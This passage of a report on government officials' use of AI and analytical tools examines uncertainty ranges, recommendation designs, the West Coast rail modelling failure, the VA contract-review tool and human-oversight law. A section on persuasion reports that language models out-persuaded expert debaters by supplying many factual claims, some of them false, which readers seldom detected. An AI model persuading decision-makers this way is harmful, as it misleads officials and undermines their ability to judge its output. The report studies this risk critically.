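From the single figure alone, the official would conclude that the wall comfortably pays for itself. The range shows that it might not, because its lower end is below the cost. She would still have to guess how likely a loss is, so the analysts could add the probability. If it is 15%, they could use the UK scale and write that a loss is "highly unlikely (10–20%)".

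The statement about evidence lets her ask whether repair costs in the other town are a fair guide. The overturning condition gives her a more precise question to ask the council, which is how many homes are really at risk. If damage is proportional to the number of homes, protecting 600 homes instead of 900 would prevent £20 million of damage, exactly the cost of the wall. If the council is planning a reservoir upstream that would protect 400 of the homes anyway, the wall would cost more than the damage it prevents.

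Researchers have tested the first two versions most directly. Van der Bles and colleagues compared single figures with ranges, but they used facts rather than forecasts and measured trust. Vivalt and Coville tested how policy staff respond to ranges of different widths, but they used study results, not a tool's forecasts. Neither team tested a statement of evidence quality, though van der Bles and colleagues encouraged others to do so. UK intelligence analysts already use such statements. The overturning condition applies the Treasury's switching value, which official guidance recommends.

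The third and fourth versions can also be combined. That would take about five sentences, which seems reasonable for a £20 million decision. For forty such decisions, a department might put the range and the overturning condition in the main table and the evidence in a note.

### Choosing the convenient end, or not choosing at all

A range lets an official who likes the wall quote £45 million and one who dislikes it quote £18 million. Some evidence supports this worry. Vivalt and Coville found in two of three analyses that people gave more weight to better-than-expected results than to worse-than-expected ones. Van der Bles and colleagues cite earlier research in which people's views on climate change and gun laws affected how they interpreted ranges.

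Their own experiment on migration figures was more reassuring. People with negative attitudes to immigration trusted the figures less, but adding a range did not affect their trust differently from anyone else's. This does not settle the matter, because the researchers measured trust and did not test which number people would pick for a speech.

Hiding the range would not remove the temptation to make a project look better, since officials also found ways to boost a single benefit-cost ratio. If the range is public, a colleague can at least see that £45 million is the top of it. Van der Bles and colleagues recommend giving the central estimate with the range, which makes selective quotation a little more obvious. Before the forecast arrives, a department can also agree how large a chance of loss it would accept.

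The other objection is that uncertainty stops people from deciding. The official in the CETaS exercise who could not decide blamed a lack of knowledge about AI, which a narrower range would not have fixed. In Vivalt and Coville's funding task, participants shown wide intervals moved some money to research but left most of it with the two programmes. More research can be a way to put off a decision, and the town may flood in any year it goes without the wall. The research is worth the delay only if its result could change what the department does.

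Often the uncertainty in an estimate could not change the decision. If the estimated benefit of the wall ranged from £25 million to £45 million, every value in the range would exceed the £20 million cost. The official could accept the evidence and build the wall without knowing the exact figure.

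## Recommendations, options and the order in which officials see them

An official who knows how much damage a flood wall would prevent still can't tell whether the town should build one, because it might do better to enlarge its drains or dig a reservoir upstream. A tool could recommend one of these options, rank all three, show the evidence for and against each, or hold back its output until the official has entered her own view.

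| Design | What the official does | Error it guards against | Cost in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One recommendation | Accepts it or overrules it | A poor choice made in haste or ignorance | Least |
| Ranked list | Compares the top few options | Overlooking a good alternative | Little, unless she reads far down |
| Evidence for and against | Weighs the evidence and chooses | Ignoring the case against a favoured option | None to two-thirds more than a recommendation, in experiments |
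| Own view first | Decides alone, then reconsiders | Adopting the tool's answer without thinking | A full unaided decision, plus the comparison |

A tool that gives a single recommendation does not help an official who disagrees with it to compare the alternatives. A ranked list shows her those alternatives, though she may still look only at the top option. The list also cannot help if it omits the best option. For example, a model that covers only river flooding may not list improvements to the drains.

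### Making people think before they see the answer

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested several ways of making people think before accepting advice. In the experiment, 199 American online workers looked at photographs of meals, and had to find the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and choose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time and ranked four replacements for it. Some participants saw this advice immediately. Others had to answer first, click a button to see the advice, or wait 30 seconds for it.

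The table shows how well people found the ingredient. The last column combines the three designs that encouraged people to think first, which did not differ significantly from one another.

| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Designs that encouraged thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |

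The extra step reduced over-reliance but barely changed overall accuracy. When the AI was right, people were correct about 72% of the time if they saw its advice immediately and 67% if they had to think first (figures inferred from the averages). This drop cancelled most of what they gained by resisting bad advice. The ranked list did not protect anyone from the AI's main mistake either, because all four suggestions replaced the wrong ingredient.

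Buçinca and colleagues write in their abstract that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. The evidence is mainly a correlation. People who liked or trusted a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. The designs' average ratings were much closer than the abstract suggests. When asked whether they would like to use the system often, people gave the thinking designs 3.62 out of 5 and immediate advice 3.78, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants did find the thinking designs more complex, and an official with forty decisions to make might soon start typing anything to get past the extra step.

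Asking officials for their view first can also make them reluctant to change it. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites research in which people often discounted advice that was far from their first judgement. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), however, pathology experts who had already made an assessment still moved about halfway towards the AI's answer, and time pressure increased the AI's influence. Moving halfway is not obviously too much, since Logg and colleagues noted that people usually give advice too little weight.

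Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed asked participants for their own decision before showing them the tool's output, because researchers need that first decision to measure reliance. This order is probably much less common in government. An official who opens a dashboard sees the output immediately, so these studies may understate its influence on her.

An official should also be able to answer "I don't know". In two studies reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people without AI suspended judgement 36% and 44% of the time. Just having the option to ask an AI almost eliminated this. A department that wants to know when its officials need a specialist should therefore ask them before they can consult the tool.

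### Evidence for and against each option

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) objects to tools that give an answer followed by a justification for it. He proposes "evaluative AI", in which the user chooses an option to examine and the tool shows the evidence for and against it. In his example, a doctor diagnoses a mark on a patient's skin. The tool narrows seven possible diagnoses to three, and the doctor can open any of them. For one type of cancer, it shows bleeding as evidence for the diagnosis and itchiness as evidence against it.

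Officials can still start with an opinion. Miller cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who kept an open mind about everything did little better than those who fixated on one diagnosis. The trainees who made the best decisions formed an early view and then looked for evidence against it. Gilbert similarly blames policy failures on nobody asking questions that would have exposed the flaws, particularly questions to the people who have to deliver the policy.

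Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, turned the proposal into a working display using this measure:

Weight of evidence = log [P(evidence if the hypothesis is true) ÷ P(evidence if it is false)]

A positive weight supports the hypothesis, and a negative weight counts against it. Suppose streets far from the river flooded last winter. If such flooding happens in 80% of towns where drains are the main problem and 20% of other towns, it is four times as likely in the first group. If drains are the main problem in one town in five, the flooding raises the odds that they are in this town from 1:4 to 1:1. Analysts can add the weights of several pieces of evidence only if the pieces are independent, so they should count two reports of the same flooded street only once.

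In the experiment, 302 members of the public judged whether house prices were low, medium or high. The researchers chose the houses so that the model was wrong for half of them.

| What participants saw | Agreed with the model when it was wrong | Disagreed when it was right | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prediction and its evidence | 74% | 18% | 17.9 minutes |
| The same evidence, with the prediction hidden | 54% | 41% | 18.6 minutes |
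| Evidence for and against every price band | 53% | 24% | 18.1 minutes |

Showing people evidence on every option greatly reduced over-reliance and slightly increased under-reliance, and they took no longer to decide. Hiding the prediction worked less well, because people could not tell what the evidence was meant to support. But the evidence could also mislead. For one expensive house, it pointed strongly to a medium price, and everyone who saw the full evidence chose medium.

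A later experiment found a larger increase in the time people took. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 people whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme, with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. People took an average of 48.5 seconds when they explored evidence without a recommendation and 28.9 seconds when they saw only a recommendation. Accuracy did not differ significantly.

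The recommendations did change how much evidence people required before they said that a theme was present. The measure was:

c = −½ [Z(H) + Z(F)]

H is the share of real themes that a person reports, F is the share of false themes that they report, and Z converts each share into standard deviations. A lower c means the person reports themes on weaker evidence. All three designs with a recommendation lowered c, including one that also let people explore alternatives. Evidence without a recommendation did not significantly change c.

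Benk and Miller call this a hidden bias, but whether it does harm depends on the decision. People without AI were very cautious about saying yes, so a lower threshold would have led them to find more real themes but also accept more false ones. In a fraud investigation, a lower threshold could catch more fraudsters but also lead officials to accuse more innocent people. Participants who knew more about the task did it better, but their knowledge did not prevent the shift.

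### Comparing programmes side by side

A display can also help people compare options without evaluating any of them. Toma and Bell (2022), in *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers' Sensitivity to Program Impact*, asked American federal officials the most they would pay for hypothetical programmes. The programmes differed in how many people they reached, how long their effects lasted and whether they changed the outcome that ultimately mattered.

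The Office of Evaluation Sciences' *Understanding and improving how policymakers respond to program impact* summarizes an experiment with 192 officials from 22 agencies. It says that doubling a program's impact raised the officials' valuations by 33%. But the experiment's estimate was an elasticity of 0.33, which means that doubling the impact raises the valuation by about 26% (2^0.33 ≈ 1.26).

Toma and Bell suggest that officials start with a rough expectation and adjust it too little, because it is hard to turn facts about a programme into a sum of money:

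Perceived impact = λ × actual impact + (1 − λ) × expected impact

Here, λ is the official's sensitivity to the evidence. If λ is 0.5 and she expects a programme to provide 1,000 person-years of benefit when it actually provides 3,000, she will value it as though it provided 2,000.

Showing two similar programmes side by side raised the elasticity from 0.33 to 0.59, so a doubling of impact would raise the valuation by about half. A calculator that converted the total cost into an annual cost per person raised it to 0.53. The calculator added no new information, since officials could have done the division themselves. In a second experiment with 500 members of the public, using both aids together roughly doubled the effect. People also felt more certain of their answers with the aids, according to the World Bank's *How sensitive are policymakers to impact?*

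More sensitivity to impact is not necessarily better judgement. An official might reasonably pay less than twice as much to help twice as many people if, say, the extra people need the help less. But the aids changed the valuations without changing the programmes, so the original valuations cannot have reflected only what the officials wanted. Comparing a flood wall with a bus route would be harder, because cost per person does not capture the difference between keeping a home and saving ten minutes.

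### Asking a chatbot or reading a dashboard

A dashboard can keep several options on screen at once, whereas a chatbot gives information in the order the user asks for it. Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, compared the two in a study of 134 managers in manufacturing and related industries. Both interfaces used the same factory data. Each manager completed three tasks, from easiest to hardest, and the table shows the average scores as a share of the maximum.

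| Task | Chatbot | Dashboard |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 93% | 86% |
| Middle | 87% | 83% |
| Hardest | 47% | 50% |

Only the difference on the easiest task was statistically clear. The chatbot required less mental effort on every task, but its advantages in effort and speed shrank after the easiest one. The managers were no more willing to act on the chatbot's information alone than on the dashboard's.

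The fixed task order makes it hard to separate the effects of difficulty and practice, and the chatbot used the outdated GPT-4o. A newer model would probably do better on the hardest task, but an official who asks only about the wall may still never learn about the drains. She could find a figure with a chatbot and compare the options in a table.

### Why a well-argued recommendation is persuasive

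Language models can write a long, fluent defence of almost any recommendation. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. The AIs moved opinion 4.6 points further than did debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition.

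The AIs seem to have won by supplying more information. They made about 37 factual claims per conversation. When the researchers limited an AI to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than coached debaters. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. These results do not prove that the claims themselves persuaded people, because the analysis compared only 13 averages and the limit also changed speed and message length.

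Participants were also very poor at noticing false claims. How much they suspected a persuader of making things up was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). A well-argued recommendation may therefore persuade an official whether or not it is right. If she cannot check its claims, she may judge it by how many reasons it contains, and a model can produce eight reasons for the wall as easily as for the drains.

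Generalists may be more exposed to this than specialists. The AIs' advantage over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. The effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 among participants whom the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, but that doesn't help an official who approves the wall the same afternoon.

The participants were not officials, and the researchers had instructed the AIs to persuade. A government tool should have no such instruction, but one that picks an option and then justifies it still gives the official a one-sided case. She could ask for an equally long case for each option, or for the strongest objections to the one she prefers. *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (2026) similarly suggests using language models to question people's interpretations and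 identify possible biases. The objections may contain false claims too, so someone still has to check any claim that would change the decision.

### When withholding a recommendation does harm

If a tool is more accurate than its users, hiding its recommendation may make their decisions worse. If a generalist cannot judge a flood engineer's evidence, showing them more of it will not necessarily help.

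The benefit of hiding a tool's prediction depends on how accurate the tool is. The model in the house-price experiment was wrong half the time, which favours hiding its prediction. If people behaved the same way with a model that was right 90% of the time, replacing the recommendation with evidence on every option would lead them to reject about six more right answers and accept only two fewer wrong ones in every 100 cases. The two effects would cancel out at about 76% accuracy. People might behave differently with a better model, but Buçinca and colleagues also found almost no overall difference with an AI that was right 75% of the time.

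Some evidence from medicine supports showing officials a recommendation. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked 35 clinicians to decide quickly whether injured children in simulated cases needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. When the clinicians saw a summary of the patient's information and a recommendation, their odds of deciding correctly were 80% higher than with no support, even though a quarter of the recommendations were wrong. The summary alone did not significantly improve decisions. Neither display slowed the clinicians down.

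The difference between the two displays could be due to chance, so the experiment does not show that the recommendation was what helped. The recommendation appeared only at the end of each case, when many clinicians had already answered, so it often served as a second opinion. Across 306 decisions with a correct recommendation, clinicians switched from a wrong answer to the right one 15 times after seeing it, and another 29 times they gave their first answer after seeing it and were right.

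### Which design suits which decision

A single recommendation suits frequent factual decisions, such as whether a claim form is complete, if tests have shown that the tool is more accurate than the people using it. Miller accepts that recommendations may be best for decisions made at scale. A ranked list is more useful when the official will work through several cases anyway and needs to know where to start, as with clinics to inspect. If the official will act only on the top item, the list works as a single recommendation but takes longer to read.

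Presenting evidence for and against each option takes more effort, so it best suits rare and expensive decisions, such as working out why a town floods. The official needs enough time, and someone must be able to judge the evidence. Asking the official for her own view first is worthwhile when she knows something the tool does not, as a social worker may after meeting a family. If she would only be guessing, the department would do better to send the question to a specialist.

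Other decisions are choices between values, so there is no right answer to test a tool against. Miller compares five kinds of decision support, including his own, and concludes that none of them helps establish what the affected people value. A tool can still show what each choice would lead to, preferably with the options side by side.

In the example of the three districts, district A's rank depended mainly on the weight given to flood protection. A minister who sees the ranks before choosing the weight can pick whichever weight sends the money where she wants it. If she has to choose and record the weight first, she can still change it afterwards, but she will have to explain why.

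## Who checks the output, and what the law asks of them

Careful wording and a well-ordered screen do little good if the figure is wrong or comes from a tool built for another purpose. Departments rely on people to notice these problems before anyone acts on the output. In a British rail competition in 2012, many people had the chance to catch a mistake, but it still got through. In an American review of veterans' contracts in 2025, officials promised that people would check a faulty tool, but outsiders have had little way to find out how well those people checked it.

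### The West Coast rail franchise

In January 2012 the Department for Transport invited companies to bid to run trains on the West Coast Main Line for at least 13 years. Rail operators have little capital, so one that promises to pay the government too much may go bankrupt and leave the department to find a replacement. To reduce this risk, the department could make a bidder's parent company commit to a loan that the operator could draw on in bad years, with larger loans for riskier bids.

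The department had no model for calculating the loan, so it used the GDP Resilience Model, which its analysts had built to help set the terms on which the government and the operator would share the risk of a downturn. The model ran a franchise's finances through 500 possible economic futures. Officials told bidders that they would raise the loan in the model until the franchise's chance of going bust fell to an acceptable level. Internally, that level was 4.4%, or 22 of the 500 futures.

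The Department for Transport's *Report of the Laidlaw Inquiry* (2012) describes what went wrong. The model converted its inputs into 2010 prices and gave its answer in 2010 prices, but officials read the answer as cash. If prices rise by 3% a year, £100 million in 2010 prices is about £156 million in the money of 2025, so a loan that looks big enough can turn out to be much too small. The inquiry put the understatement at nearly 50%. (One of its formal findings states the mistake backwards, so anyone who skipped to the findings would misunderstand it.)

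The model also assumed that a 1% fall in national income would cut rail revenue by about 1.4%, while the guidance for bidders used 1.8%. The higher figure would have required some loans to be two or three times as large. The accountants Ernst & Young estimated that, at 1.8% and with the loans the department actually set, the chance of going bust could have been about 30%, or 150 futures instead of 22.

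But the officials also used their own judgement. On 27 June 2012, 14 of them met to settle the loans for the two leading bidders, First and Virgin. The calculations gave Virgin a loan of either nothing or about £41 million, depending on how they treated First's revenue forecasts. The officials chose £40 million. The project's leader later explained in a note that a contract of this size did not seem right without a loan. For First they chose £190 million, including £50 million it had already offered. Laidlaw found that their discretion had lowered First's loan and raised Virgin's. Someone at the meeting, whose identity is blacked out in the published report, advised the officials that they were free to use their judgement. Nobody mentioned the guidance, which had committed the department to using the model.

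The papers for more senior officials and the minister then credited the model with the result. In July, a paper for the committee that had set the loans said First's loan reflected "the view taken by the Department" after adjustments for risk. The corresponding paper for a more senior committee left those words out. The minister's briefing said the department had calculated the loan to keep the risk at 4.4% across 500 futures. This is almost the reverse of automation bias, because officials overruled the tool and then presented their own judgement as its output. The minister did not know that anyone had made a judgement, so she could not have questioned it.

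She approved the award to First in August. Virgin went to court, and the government cancelled the competition in October. The National Audit Office's *Financial modelling in government* (2022) confirms that errors in models contributed to the incorrect information that bidders received. Laidlaw declined to guess whether a correct calculation would have produced a different winner, and nobody has established the answer.

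Sam Laidlaw sat on the department's board and had attended the meeting that approved the invitation to bid, so he was not a complete outsider. He also did not have a full search of officials' emails, and the department told his team not to ask officials about their personal responsibility. But he had interviews with everyone at the June meeting, and his findings were critical of the department.

### Who could have caught the mistakes

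| Who | What happened |
|---|---|
| Modellers | They apparently thought their job was to supply the model, not to check whether its results made sense |
| Model auditors | There is no record of an audit, only recollections of internal reviews that nobody had documented |
| Financial advisers | The department had used outside advisers on most earlier franchises, but not for this competition |
| Technical advisers | They raised concerns at least three times, but setting the loans was not part of their job |
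| Outside lawyers | Within days they questioned whether officials had departed from the guidance, and nobody formally passed this up |
| Senior investment committee | It asked for more information, allowed two days for it, and received an inaccurate account |
| External project reviewers | They gave the competition a green rating in July without examining the loans |
| Internal auditors | After officials objected, they limited their review to lessons learned, to follow the award |

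Most of these people could more easily have noticed the departure from the guidance than the pricing error. The modellers, an auditor or a financial adviser could have found the pricing error by tracing one figure through the model. A generalist could not have done that, but she could have asked which year's prices the answer was in without knowing anything about railways.

Time was also short. The paper for the June meeting had blank columns for the risk adjustments, and the results arrived just before the meeting began. The department was cutting staff and running several other large projects. It also hid the bidders' identities behind code names to prevent bias, which led some senior officials to stay away from meetings because they knew too much. The National Audit Office's *Lessons from cancelling the InterCity West Coast franchise competition* (2012), which drew on the same evidence,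 also lists unclear roles, stretched resources and inadequate quality assurance.

Having many checks may have made things worse. Senior officials relied heavily on the green rating, although the reviewers had not looked at the part that failed. Laidlaw suspected that people had mistaken extra procedure for protection against risk. Some officials also told him they were reluctant to raise problems because senior colleagues had seemed unreceptive when others tried.

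### Dividing the work

The government asked Nick Macpherson, the Treasury's most senior official, to find out how departments checked their other models. HM Treasury's *Review of quality assurance of Government analytical models* (2013) collected information on around 500 "business critical" models. Nearly all had some testing by their developers and a review by a colleague, but other checks varied widely.

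Macpherson's main remedy was to give each model one senior owner. The owner has to confirm that the checks were appropriate and that users understand the model's limits and are using its output properly. If somebody wants to use the model for a new purpose, the owner has to confirm that it is suitable. This rule addresses the West Coast failure, since members of the project team had known from early on that the model was not meant for setting loans.

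The owner does not have to be a specialist, but must be able to ask the right questions and be senior enough to take responsibility. The review also called for analysts to be able to say "no" when there was too little time or data, or when officials were relying on a result more than was justified. Many of the people it consulted thought lack of time was the biggest obstacle to good checking.

HM Treasury's *The Aqua Book* (2015) turned these ideas into guidance for all government analysis and set out separate roles for a commissioner, an analyst and an assurer. The current edition, the Government Analysis Function's *The AQuA Book* (2025), adds an approver. The last column below applies the roles to the West Coast competition, which took place before they existed.

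| Role | Main duties | What this person might have done in 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioner | Explain the decision, allow enough time, understand the limits of the result | Told the analysts that the model would now set loans |
| Analyst | Do the work, document the checks, report the uncertainty | Labelled the answer "2010 prices" |
| Assurer | Obtain evidence of the checks and warn the commissioner about remaining risks | Noticed that there was no record of an audit |
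| Approver | Examine the work of the analyst and assurer, and confirm that the checks were adequate | Refused to approve the model for this use |

The analyst and the assurer must be independent of each other. In a draft of the 2025 edition, *Roles and the analytical lifecycle* allows one person to fill several roles when the work is quick or simple, but never to be both analyst and assurer. Analysts should still test their own work, though someone who has misunderstood the question will probably misunderstand it again when checking the answer.

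The guidance also distinguishes verification, which means checking that the analysis is free of errors and meets its specification, from validation, which means checking that it suits its purpose. A model that gives answers in 2010 prices might pass verification for its original job and still be dangerous when used to set a loan in cash terms. The 2025 edition applies the same approach to "black box" models, including AI, whose inner workings are hard to inspect.

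These roles would probably have exposed the pricing error. They would have helped less with the June meeting because they mainly govern the analysis, whereas the officials' mistakes lay in how they departed from it and how they later described the decision. The 2013 review does recommend that advice based on a model should summarise how the model was checked, including how far experts had challenged it. An honest summary in August 2012 would have listed worryingly few checks.

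### Two thousand "munchable" contracts

In February 2025 President Trump gave federal agencies 30 days to review their contracts. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs 170 hospitals and nearly 1,200 clinics, has about 76,000 contracts. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body then run by Elon Musk, came to help with the review. ProPublica (2025), an American investigative news organisation, obtained his code and the contracts it had flagged, and interviewed him about both.

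Lavingia had nearly 15 years' experience in software and business, but none in health care or government, and no formal training in AI. He started on 17 March and finished the first version of his tool on his second day, using AI to help write the code. The tool used a language model to classify each contract by whether it was "munchable", meaning that the VA could do without it. It flagged more than 2,000 contracts as munchable.

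The model received only the first 10,000 characters of each document, about 2,500 words. Lavingia said he had to use an older model because the VA already had a contract for it. From this text, the model had to extract the contract's value and judge whether the work directly supported patient care. Lavingia's instructions did not explain how the VA operates or which contracts federal law requires.

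The model valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. Public databases had the correct values. An official would not need to know anything about hospitals to be suspicious of 1,100 contracts with the same price, which would total about $37 billion.

Other mistakes were harder for an outsider to see. ProPublica found that the model had flagged internet services for VA offices as too far removed from clinical care. It also flagged the maintenance of ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients safely. It had found no details of the lift contract, and it treated the lack of evidence that the work was essential as a reason to cancel it.

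Lavingia and his colleagues revised the instructions after seeing some results, but the only revisions ProPublica could link to past errors addressed the tool flagging too few contracts. Correcting errors in only one direction pushes the total towards the answer somebody wanted, as with the savings forecasts.

Lavingia did not defend the tool's accuracy. He said that he would never recommend that anyone run his code and follow its output, and that no contract ended without human review. He also said that VA staff had later corrected the wrong values. The VA's press secretary said that decisions followed multiple reviews by employees, including contracting experts and senior staff.

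The quality of those reviews is hard to judge. Many people inside the VA told ProPublica they could not see who made the final decisions. In an earlier round, before Lavingia arrived, staff sometimes had only hours to defend a contract, and an internal email limited the justification to 255 characters. That shows how the department had recently treated its specialists, but not how it reviewed the tool's list.

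ProPublica identified at least two dozen flagged contracts that the VA had cancelled, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing device used in cancer research. The VA may have cancelled some of these for other reasons, and reviewers may have saved hundreds of other flagged contracts from cancellation. ProPublica reported that Senators Richard Blumenthal and Angus King asked the VA's inspector general to investigate.

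A proper review was feasible because preventing a wrongful cancellation only required people to read the contracts on the list. At half an hour each, 25 people could have read 2,000 contracts in a 40-hour week. Lavingia was right that nobody could read all of the VA's contracts in a month, but the review didn't require that.

### What each arrangement adds

An analyst who knows a model can explain what its output means, but that knowledge is useful only if it reaches the official making the decision. Somebody at the Department for Transport presumably knew that the loan model used 2010 prices, and Lavingia knew that his tool stopped reading after 10,000 characters. Officials would have read a list of contracts headed "based on the first few pages only" very differently from one headed "munchable".

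Understanding the model would not have taught Lavingia what a ceiling lift is for. A nurse could have corrected that error in seconds, and a contracts officer would have known which services the law required the VA to buy. Specialists have limited time, so it makes sense for them to focus on the decisions that would do the most harm if wrong. They also sometimes reject too many correct outputs, so they should see the tool's reasons and track record as well as its answer.

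Training can teach a generalist a few questions that work in any sector, though it cannot make her a rail financier or a nurse. She can ask what information the tool used, what it was designed for, what units the answer is in, and who has checked it. Two of these questions would have exposed the main faults in the loan model. She also needs to know what to do if the answers are bad. At the Department for Transport, several people voiced doubts, but the doubts did not reach anyone who would stop the award.

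A record of reasons lets others check the decision itself. All 14 people at the June meeting gave interviews within months, but their accounts conflicted. The draft minutes were short, and the final ones were even shorter. Officials needed only one line to record the calculated figures for Virgin's loan, the £40 million they chose, and their view that a contract of this size needed a loan. Anyone who knew the guidance could then have objected before the letters went out.

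The record should cover decisions to follow the tool as well as decisions to override it. If an official has to write a paragraph only when she disagrees, agreeing becomes the easier option, particularly when she is tired or rushed. Records of both kinds also help a department find out which officials' overrides improve on the tool. However, busy officials will paste in the same sentence every time. Asking for reasons only in every important case and a random sample of routine ones would make this less likely.

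### The legal duties

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, divides responsibility between the developer of a high-risk AI system and the organisation that uses it. Under Article 14, the developer must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias.

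Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The article does not define competence. A department could reasonably read it as knowledge of the tool, the sector, or both, and the VA case shows how much that choice matters.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Amendments agreed in 2026 moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act, which include decisions about public benefits and asylum, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Public bodies have until August 2030 to bring older systems into compliance.

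Awareness of automation bias is a modest goal, since in the European Commission's own experiment on hiring and lending, the biased AI changed whom participants chose despite a warning. The Act's list of high-risk uses also doesn't cover all the tools that officials rely on. A ranking of districts, a forecast for a minister or a summary of a consultation would usually fall outside it. A model for setting rail loans usually would too, as would, most likely, a tool for reviewing contracts, so Articles 14 and 26 would probably not have applied to either of the failures above.

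English law covers more of these decisions because it governs how officials use their power rather than the software. When Parliament gives an official discretion, she must not "fetter" it by applying a rule so rigidly that she never considers whether a case is different. In *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1970), the company had spent over £4 million on gas cylinders, but the government refused it a grant because the cylinders cost about £20 each and its policy excluded items under £25. The House of Lords accepted the policy, provided officials remained willing to listen to anyone with something new to say.

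An official must also make the decision herself. In *Lavender v Minister of Housing* (1970), a minister had refused permission to dig gravel on farmland because his policy was to refuse unless the Minister of Agriculture agreed. The court overturned the refusal because the Minister of Agriculture had in effect made the decision. An official who always follows a score could face the same objection, even if the score is very accurate. She may give the score great weight, but she must be genuinely willing to depart from it.

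The West Coast officials had nearly the opposite problem, because they used their discretion after telling bidders that they would follow a calculation. English courts generally expect public bodies to follow their published policies unless they have good reason not to, and procurement law also requires them to treat bidders equally. Laidlaw took no view on whether the department had broken the law. But before a department publishes a method, it needs to decide whether officials may depart from it, and on what grounds.

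Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in 2019, is more specific about what officials must do. It covers federal systems that make or help make decisions affecting the rights or interests of a person or organisation. Departments answer a questionnaire that places each system at one of four levels of impact. At the two highest levels, a person must make the final decision. The requirements for training and expert review also increase with the level, so a department cannot meet them just by naming an overseer. Like the EU's rules, though, the directive mainly concerns individual cases and does little for a policy official using a forecast.

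### Whether people can do what the rules require

Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies that rely on people to oversee such tools. Some forbid decisions made by software alone, some insist that officials can override the output, and some require their involvement to be "meaningful". Green argues that all of them assume people can judge when an algorithm is wrong and correct it, which people have not been shown to be able to do. He adds that the policies do harm by making faulty tools look safe and by letting developers and departments shift the blame to the human overseer when something goes wrong.

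The VA case fits this second point. Lavingia and the department both answered criticism of the tool by pointing to human review, but neither showed how many errors the reviewers had caught. If the reviews were thorough, the department could have settled the matter by publishing that number. The promise of review also made it easier to use a tool that its builder did not trust.

The evidence on people's ability to oversee these tools is more mixed than Green suggests. Most of the bail judges, and the professionals in the European experiment, were poor at telling when to overrule their tools, but two groups of child-protection workers used theirs more successfully. Both groups had information that their tools lacked, and the social workers in the team trial also had colleagues to argue with. The 14 officials who set the West Coast loans had colleagues and the power to override their tool too,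 but they used that power badly. The authority to override is therefore not enough, although it is the easiest thing for most oversight rules to provide.

One reply to Green is that catching errors is only part of the overseer's job. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, describe several other parts, including treating people with dignity and giving them somebody to hold accountable. A claimant may want a person to hear her case even if that person is no more accurate than the software. This is a fair point about benefits and asylum, but it does not justify a rule whose stated purpose is accuracy. Crootof and colleagues also criticise lawmakers for inserting a person without working out what that person should do, or how the person and the machine will interact.

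Johann Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, accepts that overseers are unreliable and proposes designing institutions to allow for this, as democracies do with politicians. He wants overseers to justify their decisions and answer to others for them. The independent assurer role in the Aqua Book rests on similar reasoning. This seems better than trusting one official to stay alert, though the West Coast competition also had layers of scrutiny, and people at each layer were reassured by the others.

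Green would make a department show that an algorithm is suitable for the decision at all, and produce evidence that its proposed oversight works, before the public can review and approve the plan. He does not want the software to decide alone. Critics could reasonably object that this is slow, and that nobody holds existing decisions to such a standard. Officials working in a hurry without a tool also make mistakes, and they will keep making them while a good tool is delayed. Public approval is much easier to defend for a tool that helps decide who loses a benefit than for a dashboard of staff numbers, where it would be excessive.

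A department can gather the evidence he demands without taking years, by testing its overseers with errors it has planted. Suppose it gives an official 60 outputs, 20 of them wrong, and she catches 12 of the 20. Her catch rate is 60%, but with so few errors her true rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 81%. If ten officials together catch 120 of 200, the range for the group narrows to roughly 53% to 67%, or somewhat wider if they differ a lot from one another. The department also needs to count how many correct outputs each official rejects, since somebody who rejects everything will catch every error.

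Officials who know they are being tested will probably be more careful than usual, so it is better to mix the planted errors into ordinary work and remove them before they can affect a decision. The VA could have done this with contracts that its hospitals had already confirmed were essential, such as the one for ceiling lifts.
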